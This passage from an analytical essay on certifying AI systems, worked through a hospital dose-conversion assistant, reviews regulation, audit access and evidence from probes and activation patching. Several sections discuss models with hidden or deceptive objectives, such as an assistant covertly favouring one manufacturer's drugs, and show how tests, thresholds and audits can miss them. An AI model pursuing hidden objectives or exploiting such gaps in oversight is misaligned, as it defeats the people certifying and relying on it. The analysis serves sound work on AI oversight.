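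If the hospital also wanted the assistant to send nurses free-text advice that no one reviewed, verifier strength would probably score 0 as well. Konrad and colleagues welcome that result. When nobody can check a model's outputs, they would let it support a named person's decision but not act alone.

Their own survey suggests how demanding the rule is. They grade the regulation of AI in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and all five get a "low" on at least one condition. An individual hospital can supply what its regulator doesn't require, but if a low grade counts as a zero, the survey contains no example of a regulatory system that already works as they recommend. It also omits aircraft software, the best-established field in which examiners require evidence about inner workings.

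The scheme has a more serious gap in dealing with hidden objectives. Konrad and colleagues accept that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, and that it is plausibly the most direct signal of a deceptive objective. Yet none of the six conditions explicitly requires it. A deployment could score 1 on all of them while the assistant covertly favoured one manufacturer's drugs, unless the certifier used verifier strength to demand a search for hidden objectives. Their argument succeeds against requiring internal evidence in every case, but it does not settle the dispute over absence claims.

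### Belief without transparency

Konrad and colleagues' argument concerns permission, which leaves open whether anyone has good reason to believe an opaque system's output. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that people can have good reason, and calls this position computational reliabilism. It applies the reliabilists' standard to algorithms, so a person is justified in believing an output if the algorithm tends to give true outputs over the relevant range of cases.

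Durán doesn't think a good test score is enough to justify believing a model's output. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored an AUC of 0.954, which Durán treats as about 95 per cent accuracy, although AUC measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. When the researchers shuffled the labels, performance fell to chance, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing its classification of a face. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network or in established knowledge connected these to the distance between someone's eyes.

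Reliability therefore needs three kinds of support. The first is technical evidence, which includes error rates, validation against real data, and the record of the methods used. The second is scientific practice, which covers the builders' expertise and the system's fit with established theory. The third is social and includes replication and criticism by other experts. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses. Their criticism helped establish when doctors should rely on the proposal, and further laboratory tests supported the proposal.

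A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. According to Durán, IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, did well in the United States but often disagreed with doctors in South Korea and Denmark. Abulibdeh and colleagues put its agreement with Danish clinicians at 33 per cent. This supports Konrad and colleagues' view that a licence should cover a stated use.

For dose conversions, Durán's position seems right. A nurse can reasonably believe the assistant if it has a clean record on the ward's orders, pharmacists helped design the tests, and other hospitals have repeated them. But Durán doesn't specify how much each kind of support should count, or what to do when they conflict, so a certifier would have to decide both. Much of the support comes from documents about how developers built the system, which an examiner with only black-box access wouldn't have.

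Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust without tracing the light that forms each image. They trust it partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it. Those laws explain how microscopes work, and nobody has a comparable account of how a language model works.

### Why a crash test works

Stanovsky and colleagues argue against current AI regulation on the grounds that tests of deep learning, unlike tests of aircraft, cars and drugs, don't rest on a causal theory. They quote and dispute a US senator's claim that "AI safety is no different", which the senator gave as a reason to copy the rules for those products.

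The main example is the car crash test. Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because the slower crash involves less deceleration and therefore less force. One test therefore covers a range of speeds. Engineers can also use the theory to tell where the result stops applying, since a head-on test reveals little about a crash from the side.

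Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy, built with deep learning, that must refuse dangerous requests. A regulator writes test questions in which, by accident, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that has learned to refuse whenever it hears "help" passes the test, but then answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". Regulators could remove this shortcut by rewriting the questions, but without a theory of what the model responds to, they can't know which other shortcuts remain. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark, however large, can show how a model will behave in future.

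A random sample of the ward's own orders bounds the failure rate on similar orders without any causal theory, so that conclusion is too strong. Theory is needed to apply the result to different orders. Crash tests likewise need physics, because nobody crashes a random sample of cars at the speeds of real accidents.

Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate the reply about representative tests and answer that developers change their models until they pass, which is a good objection to how many companies use benchmarks. Suppose 20 versions of the assistant are each bad enough to have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer submits them one after another, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the certifier reuses the same questions, the developer can also learn from each failure, which makes a pass more likely. A certifier can address much of this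 problem by drawing new orders for every attempt and stating on the certificate how many versions failed first.

Despite their emphasis on causal theory, Stanovsky and colleagues don't ask regulators to inspect models. They think interpretability research is nowhere near able to give the guarantees regulators need. Like Konrad and colleagues, they want to regulate how models are used. Where a malfunction would be too dangerous, they say a person should have to approve every action, however well the model has done on tests. Where the risk is acceptable, the product should carry a warning label, as cigarettes do.

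The first of these rules would be hard to follow on the ward. At one minute per order, 500 orders a day would take a pharmacist more than eight hours. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that such a reviewer may become a "rubber stamp". EASA similarly warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, because that person also needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

### A surgeon and a thousand copies

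Stanovsky and colleagues also reject the comparison with people, because punishment can change how a person behaves but can't reform an AI system. Konrad and colleagues partly answer this, since their scheme holds the hospital or company responsible, which can respond to a fine. The harder problem is that much of what makes a professional licence informative depends on facts about human beings.

A surgical examination covers a small sample of what a surgeon will have to do. Examiners can generalise from it because human abilities tend to go together, and because they know how surgeons usually fail. Model abilities are much less connected. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite work on language models that recognise letters but can't reliably count them. That unevenness is a good reason to license one use at a time, but it also makes an examination less informative about a model than about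 a surgeon. Monitoring and revocation transfer better to models, because they depend on observed results.

A fault in a shared AI assistant also affects every hospital that uses it. Suppose 300 hospitals each employ a pharmacist for this work, and each pharmacist independently has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring signatures. On average, three hospitals have the problem, and there is practically no chance that all 300 do. If the hospitals instead use the same assistant, with a 1 per cent chance of the same fault, the average is still three, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every hospital has the problem, and otherwise none does. A regulator that wants to avoid a national disaster should therefore ask for stronger evidence about the assistant than about any one pharmacist.

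Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model as an example of this kind of exposure. More than half of US hospitals used the model, which warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital.

Copies do have one advantage over people. If one hospital finds a fault in the assistant, the developer can correct it for all 300, whereas correcting one pharmacist doesn't correct the others. To benefit, hospitals would have to pool their records and know which version each of them runs. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that an agreed plan for future changes was disclosed for only 16.7 per cent of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024.

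### Which comparisons hold

Medicine is the best guide for reliability. The hospital can treat dose conversion much as a regulator treats a drug whose mechanism is uncertain. It can run a trial on representative orders, such as the silent run alongside the pharmacists, and then monitor the results. The comparison no longer holds when the developer changes the model or the hospital changes the orders it gives the model. Current practice with AI devices is a poor guide because it shows only what regulators have been willing to accept.

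Medicine offers no guide to testing conditional obedience, because a drug doesn't follow rules. A trial can show that patients recovered, but whether the drug cured them for the right reason isn't a question anyone asks. Aviation is closer to the signature rule, because its Level A criterion requires proof that each condition independently affects the decision. Examiners can demand that proof for the gate, which is ordinary code. For the assistant itself, varied test orders and activation patching can supply only part of the proof, because nobody has a list of everything that might influence a release. The aviation comparison therefore supports moving the rule into ordinary code more than it supports certifying the model from its internals.

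Professional licensing covers both reliability and obedience, but its assurance of obedience depends on a person who understands the rule and is accountable for breaking it. This matters most for conditions such as lawfulness, which nobody can specify fully enough for a gate to check. A pharmacist who approves a doubtful order can lose their licence. If the assistant approves the order, the hospital is penalised, even though it may have had no way of knowing whether the assistant considered the law at all.

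## What do laws ask for, and what can examiners see?

Before accepting liability for the assistant's decisions, the hospital wants to know that someone other than the seller has examined the model. Whether anyone has depends on what the law requires and what the developer agrees to show. As of December 2026, documents and test results are mostly enough to satisfy the best-known AI rules, and much of that evidence comes from the developer.

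### What the rules accept as evidence

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence it accepts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 14, 15 and 43) | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documents, test results, declared accuracy | Often only the developer; an outside body for some products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | Applies since August 2025 | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests | The developer, outside evaluators under a voluntary code, and the European Commission |
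| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | The developer |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Voluntary | Test results and a questionnaire | The company using the system; others can repeat the tests |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the National Law Review, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a category that probably includes the ward assistant. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

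*Article 14*, which the amendment left unchanged, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Among other things, the overseer must be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act doesn't define how faithful an interpretation must be, so a developer could comply by providing a picture of which words the model attended to, which may reveal little about its reasoning. That objection would be fair if the article were about reasoning, but it is about the output, and a pharmacist can correctly interpret "250 micrograms" without knowing how the assistant produced it.

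Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The developer must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum.

Article 43 determines who checks compliance. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own system and no outside body takes part. In ISO/IEC terms, the result is a declaration, not a certificate. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. Medical devices follow their existing procedures, which often involve a notified body too.

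A notified body can see more than most examiners of AI. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, it gets access to the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it. It can also get white-box access, examining the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that their failures could affect the EU as a whole. It applies from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes adversarial testing,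 in which testers try to provoke failures. Article 55 doesn't mention probes or activations, but "the state of the art" could come to include them without a change to the law.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's main document, the Model Report, draws on independent external evaluations of the model and independent reviews of its security, according to *AI Audits*, a memo comparing audit rules. A developer may do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models itself and request access to them, including their source code. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July amendment gave the Commission's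 AI Office a larger enforcement role.

SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the Act doesn't require them to involve any. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it has none.

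SB 1047, a predecessor bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring outside safety assessments and a way to shut models down. Even the milder state laws have powerful opponents. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order to combat state AI regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

Singapore's AI Verify makes the most modest claims. Companies run tests for properties such as robustness and bias, and answer questions about how they govern the system. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best existing framework because it mostly keeps to properties that tests can measure. For the ward assistant, such a report could cover the error rate on dose conversions, but not whether the assistant has a hidden objective.

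### American proposals for outside examiners

Several US proposals from 2026 would make more use of outside examiners. The most prominent model comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for it. As Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes it, the government would set safety standards and license expert organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would gain "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty.

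In June, members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require independent verification organisations to hold a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Fathom says these organisations would have to examine models with their own tools and methods instead of only checking a company's paperwork.

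The proposals differ most on what happens after a bad result. Under the House draft, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or deter a model's release if an outside assessment finds an unacceptable risk. OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. A developer has less reason to fix a fault if nobody can act on the certifier's report.

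Another federal text, the US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), is more like SB 53. It defines a frontier AI framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Like SB 53, it doesn't treat giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment. Developers could therefore give examiners access to a model before release without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

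New York and California also have proposals. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in July, concerns third-party checks on whether developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. In June, two California legislators announced that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, so that the bills would work together on standards for independent assessment, as MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports.

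None of these texts settles whether an examiner must look inside a model. An examiner with "its own tools and methods" might use a probe or send the model a long list of questions.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws have begun to presume evidence that outside examiners cannot obtain. They call the difference the audit gap. For each rule they compare two levels of access:

- A is the level that the rule's accepted evidence implicitly assumes.
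- V is the highest level that independent examiners routinely get.

Their scale has five steps: behavioural access, documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and examination by a state with special powers. If a rule assumes white-box access and examiners get only documents, the gap is two steps. They base V on the voluntary agreements that developers made in 2024 and 2025 with the testing groups UK AISI, Apollo Research, METR and FAR.AI, and leave out one-off arrangements.

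The inventory lists 21 instruments. Of these, 17 are national or international measures from 13 jurisdictions, and four are included for comparison: the vetoed SB 1047, the OECD's 2019 recommendation, a UN resolution and the companies' own safety frameworks. Every instrument except the UN resolution has a colour. Green means that examiners already have enough access, amber that a controlled access arrangement could close the gap, and red that the necessary access is not in use at scale. Three instruments are red, 16 are amber, and only AI Verify is even partly green.

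Those results involve a good deal of judgement. Eight of the amber instruments should be green by the definition, because they assume only behavioural access, which outside examiners already have. Seth and Sankarapu list SB 53 as assuming behavioural access and documents, yet they colour it red. In a diagram, they place it much further along the scale, at grey-box access and internal evidence. They colour the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy amber although they assign it no access level.

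Their explanation of the SB 53 entry clears up some of this. They reason that a transparency report is meaningful only if the developer can show that its model lacks certain dangerous properties, such as hidden objectives, which they judge tests and documents can't show. The colour therefore reflects a gap between what the developer claims and what the evidence can support, more than a difference between two levels of access. That gap is real for claims that a property is absent, since finding nothing in a model's outputs is weak evidence against an objective that no feasible test would reveal.

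It is less clear that the laws demand such claims. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk and to summarise what it found, which it can do while admitting doubt. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it holds its judgement about biological and chemical weapons "with some uncertainty". It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Outsiders can't fully verify those ratings, but they aren't proof that the risks are absent, and Anthropic doesn't present them as such.

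Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They accept that reasonable reviewers may disagree about borderline colours, and they recorded their reasons for each entry so that others can repeat the exercise. They also concede that some of the gap may be intentional, because regulators often ask for orderly procedures where nobody can verify the outcome. When they recoloured the five most doubtful amber entries, the gap remained for absence claims, which is unsurprising because they had already judged that such claims can't be verified from behaviour.

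Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, so they belong to the industry whose evidence they want regulators to change. The inventory is best read as an argument about how to interpret the laws. Its most useful recommendation, which doesn't depend on the colours, is that legal texts should separate claims that tests can support, such as a bounded error rate, from claims that a model lacks a hidden property.

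### What weakens outside testing

Tests of outputs need the least access, but examiners often can't run them independently. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. The developer can influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the examiners publish. Readers may not learn the exact test conditions, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

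Selective publication can make even honest tests misleading. Suppose an assistant gets 1 per cent of orders wrong. A random test of 100 orders has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no error. If the developer commissions five such tests from different examiners, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will find no error. Publishing only a clean test would give the hospital the wrong impression, even though every examiner did the work properly. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and auditors who choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's.

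Assessors who are free to choose their tests may still lack good ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

Short access limits what even a good test can show. The hospital needed about 55 million clean tests to bound fatal dose errors over ten years. An examiner who may send ten requests a second for two weeks can run about 12 million. If all of them were clean, they would show an error rate below about one in four million, but the hospital needs a limit of one in 18 million. The examiner would also have no time left to investigate odd results.

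The developer may then update the model. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but whether a smaller change qualifies is open to dispute. Brundage and colleagues propose that the frequency of checks depend on how quickly things change. Auditors would make infrequent checks of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, carry out a new review after each major release or incident, and monitor the live service's behaviour automatically.

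If developers choose and pay their examiners, an examiner who finds many faults may lose the next contract. Fathom's competitive market of licensed verifiers could have this problem if verifiers compete on leniency. The New York bill bars a large developer's affiliates from acting as its third-party verifier, but an unaffiliated firm can still depend on that developer's fees.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of all financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of them work at organisations that test or certify products or AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their warnings about auditors are more credible because more auditing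 would bring these organisations more work.

### What keeps examiners out of the model

Developers have commercial reasons to keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods private, because these are trade secrets that a competitor could use. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. An examiner who relies on such a summary needs some reason to trust the system that wrote it.

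The weights also raise a security problem. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards or remove them through further training. Storing the weights in more places creates more opportunities for theft, so examiners usually have to work on the developer's machines or in another protected environment.

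Even with access, few people can do the work. An examiner has to know how to build probes and patch activations, and how the results can mislead. Many people with these skills work for developers, and long waiting periods before they may audit a former employer would shrink the supply further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms form consortia or subcontract to specialists. Seth and Sankarapu add that the leading evaluators are mostly in the United States and Britain, so regulators elsewhere might have to rely on foreign organisations to check compliance with their own laws.

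There is also no law or agreed standard that specifies how accurate a deception probe must be, or how large a patching effect must be to count as evidence. A developer can therefore report whichever figure looks best, such as a high AUC for a probe that misses most deception at a strict threshold.

Some of these obstacles disappear for models with downloadable weights. Seth and Sankarapu note that their comparison assumes the provider controls access and does not hold for such models. Yet they write that the method for the best-known deception probe exists but "the access to run it does not", although its inventors used a Llama model that anyone can download. A hospital that wanted internal evidence about its assistant could choose an open-weight model and hire its own examiners. The examiners still might not get the model's training data or the version from before its safety training.

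### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

An examiner's access can also depend on governments. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. Eight days later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that UK AISI had received no access before the release, although similar American organisations had. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

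A likely reason emerged later that month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the dispute also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

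By 11 October the administration had reversed its request and the restriction had ended, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI later ran Mythos 5.1 through its simulated attack scenarios, and it tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before that model's release.

The UK institute is unusually well placed among outside examiners because it has government money, skilled staff and a record of working with the leading developers. But developers gave it access voluntarily, so a request from another government could end that access within weeks. If certification had depended on the institute's tests, Mythos 5.1 could not have been certified on the day of release.

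The model still received some outside examination despite the loss of access. METR's findings from external testing were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research by itself. The public could also use Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, so examiners without special access could have studied much of the model's ordinary behaviour after the release. They would have learned least about its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, because Fable's safeguards block many of the requests that would reveal them.

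A legal right of access would make this kind of examination more dependable. The European Commission has such a right for the most capable general-purpose models, but EU law doesn't oblige developers to give British testers access. A British law might not guarantee access either, if the US government restricted exports of the model. It did so briefly in June 2026, when it barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

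### Stating how much an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues' four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, differ partly in how much the auditors take on trust. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, but at the higher levels they check more for themselves, including how the company secures its models, uses them internally and makes decisions about safety.

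The proposal recommends that all developers of frontier models start at the lowest level, which it describes as the peak of current practice. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second. Buyers could speed this up. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. A public hospital, for example, could make an audit a condition of its contract without waiting for a new law.

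The levels measure the depth of an audit, not the quality of the system, and the hospital would need to know both. A careful second-level audit might conclude that the assistant is unfit for the ward. The highest level could also mislead a reader who saw only its description. It aims to rule out serious deception by the company, but an honest developer can still be unaware of an objective that its model acquired in training. The certificate should therefore state both the assurance level and the specific claims the auditors checked.

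### A trial of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu want to add internal evidence to the voluntary testing that developers already permit. They propose a pilot in which a developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in context C". In their example, the model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer supports the claim with ordinary refusal statistics and three kinds of internal evidence:

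| Evidence | What the developer has to show | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The activations reveal whether a prompt calls for the behaviour | AUC of at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios kept back for the test |
| Activation patching | Switching off certain components makes the model refuse less often | An effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate |
| Comparison before and after training | The probe's direction, or the mechanism, arose during safety training | Any positive difference |

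An independent examiner then repeats the analysis inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can run code on the weights without letting anyone copy them. The examiner runs the developer's published code and records every departure from it. The two sides agree in advance on the amount of computing, for example one day on a single high-end AI chip. This caps the developer's costs and keeps the examiner from searching indefinitely for a bad result. The examiner or another independent body sets the minimums, and the parties can only make them stricter. The examiner publishes the outcome even if the results can't be reproduced.

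Several parts of this plan would improve on current practice regardless of what evidence examiners used. Fixing thresholds in advance prevents a developer from choosing a favourable one afterwards, and compulsory publication addresses the problem of the five commissioned tests.

The minimums are weaker than they look. The 0.95 figure draws on results from a deception probe, but the example claim is about refusing harmful requests. A probe that detects whether a prompt calls for a refusal identifies only the type of request, and the model may still comply.

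The patching threshold depends on how much the refusal rate normally varies. If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between batches, switching off a component needs to lower the rate by only 3 points to pass. A fall of that size, 1.5 standard deviations, would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the rates follow a bell curve. A developer who tried 20 components with no real effect, using one batch for each, would have about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one that passed. If the examiner repeated the successful test on new prompts, the risk would fall back to about 7 per cent, so the repetition protects against chance results more than the threshold does. The third minimum is any positive difference, so almost any measurable change would pass.

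A larger problem is that Seth and Sankarapu limit the pilot to claims that an examiner can decide on a set of test cases. That includes "The model refuses these requests" but excludes "The model has no hidden objective", because no list of prompts can decide it. The pilot could explain how a model produces behaviour that tests can already measure, which might help an examiner judge whether the behaviour will last in new situations. But it would do little to verify the claims of absence that Seth and Sankarapu use to argue for internal evidence.

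It would also leave out the largest models for now. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and limited patching are feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above 405 billion, current enclaves are too slow to run the full analysis securely, and examiners would need a copy of the model from before safety training for comparison, which developers are reluctant to share. Researchers have already built probes for much larger open-weight models outside enclaves, so the main difficulty with probes is protecting the weights.

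The pilot could still help test the ward's signature rule. The developer would claim that the assistant releases an order only with a valid second signature. The examiners would repeat the patching inside the enclave on their own test orders, and might find that the components the developer identified respond to notes rather than signatures.

### Giving weak evidence official standing

Regulators who accept internal evidence might give it too much authority. A hospital manager who sees a probe score, an effect size and a digital seal from a secure enclave on a government form could easily take them for proof. The seal would show only that the examiners ran the stated code on the stated weights, not that the code measured the right thing.

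Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that no single result would decide the matter, and that agreement between three methods justifies more confidence than any one of them alone. How much more confidence it justifies depends on whether the methods are prone to the same errors, as with repeated searches for a hidden objective. The risk of shared errors is considerable here, because one flaw in the test cases could distort all three results, and the comparison before and after training may track the same direction that the probe uses.

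They say that if the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support instead of standardising a poor substitute. They would reconsider their proposal if internal evidence proved no better than well-designed tests at distinguishing a sound model from a cleverly misaligned one. That is a reasonable standard, and it favours running the pilot before any law refers to it. But institutions may find it hard to stop once companies have built products and teams around a particular score.

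Regulators already formally accept behavioural evidence with known weaknesses, such as adversarial tests that a developer runs on its own model. Excluding internal evidence because it is imperfect would hold it to a stricter standard. Requiring it would go too far, however, because nobody has shown that examiners can produce it reliably for the largest models.

Certification errors matter more if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal to give developers some legal immunity if they prove that they met safety standards. Under such a law, a patient harmed by the ward assistant might find it harder to win compensation because a weak probe result had helped the developer get its certificate. Legislators could avoid this by letting an alarming internal result justify more tests or a refusal to certify, while giving the developer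 no legal protection for a reassuring one.
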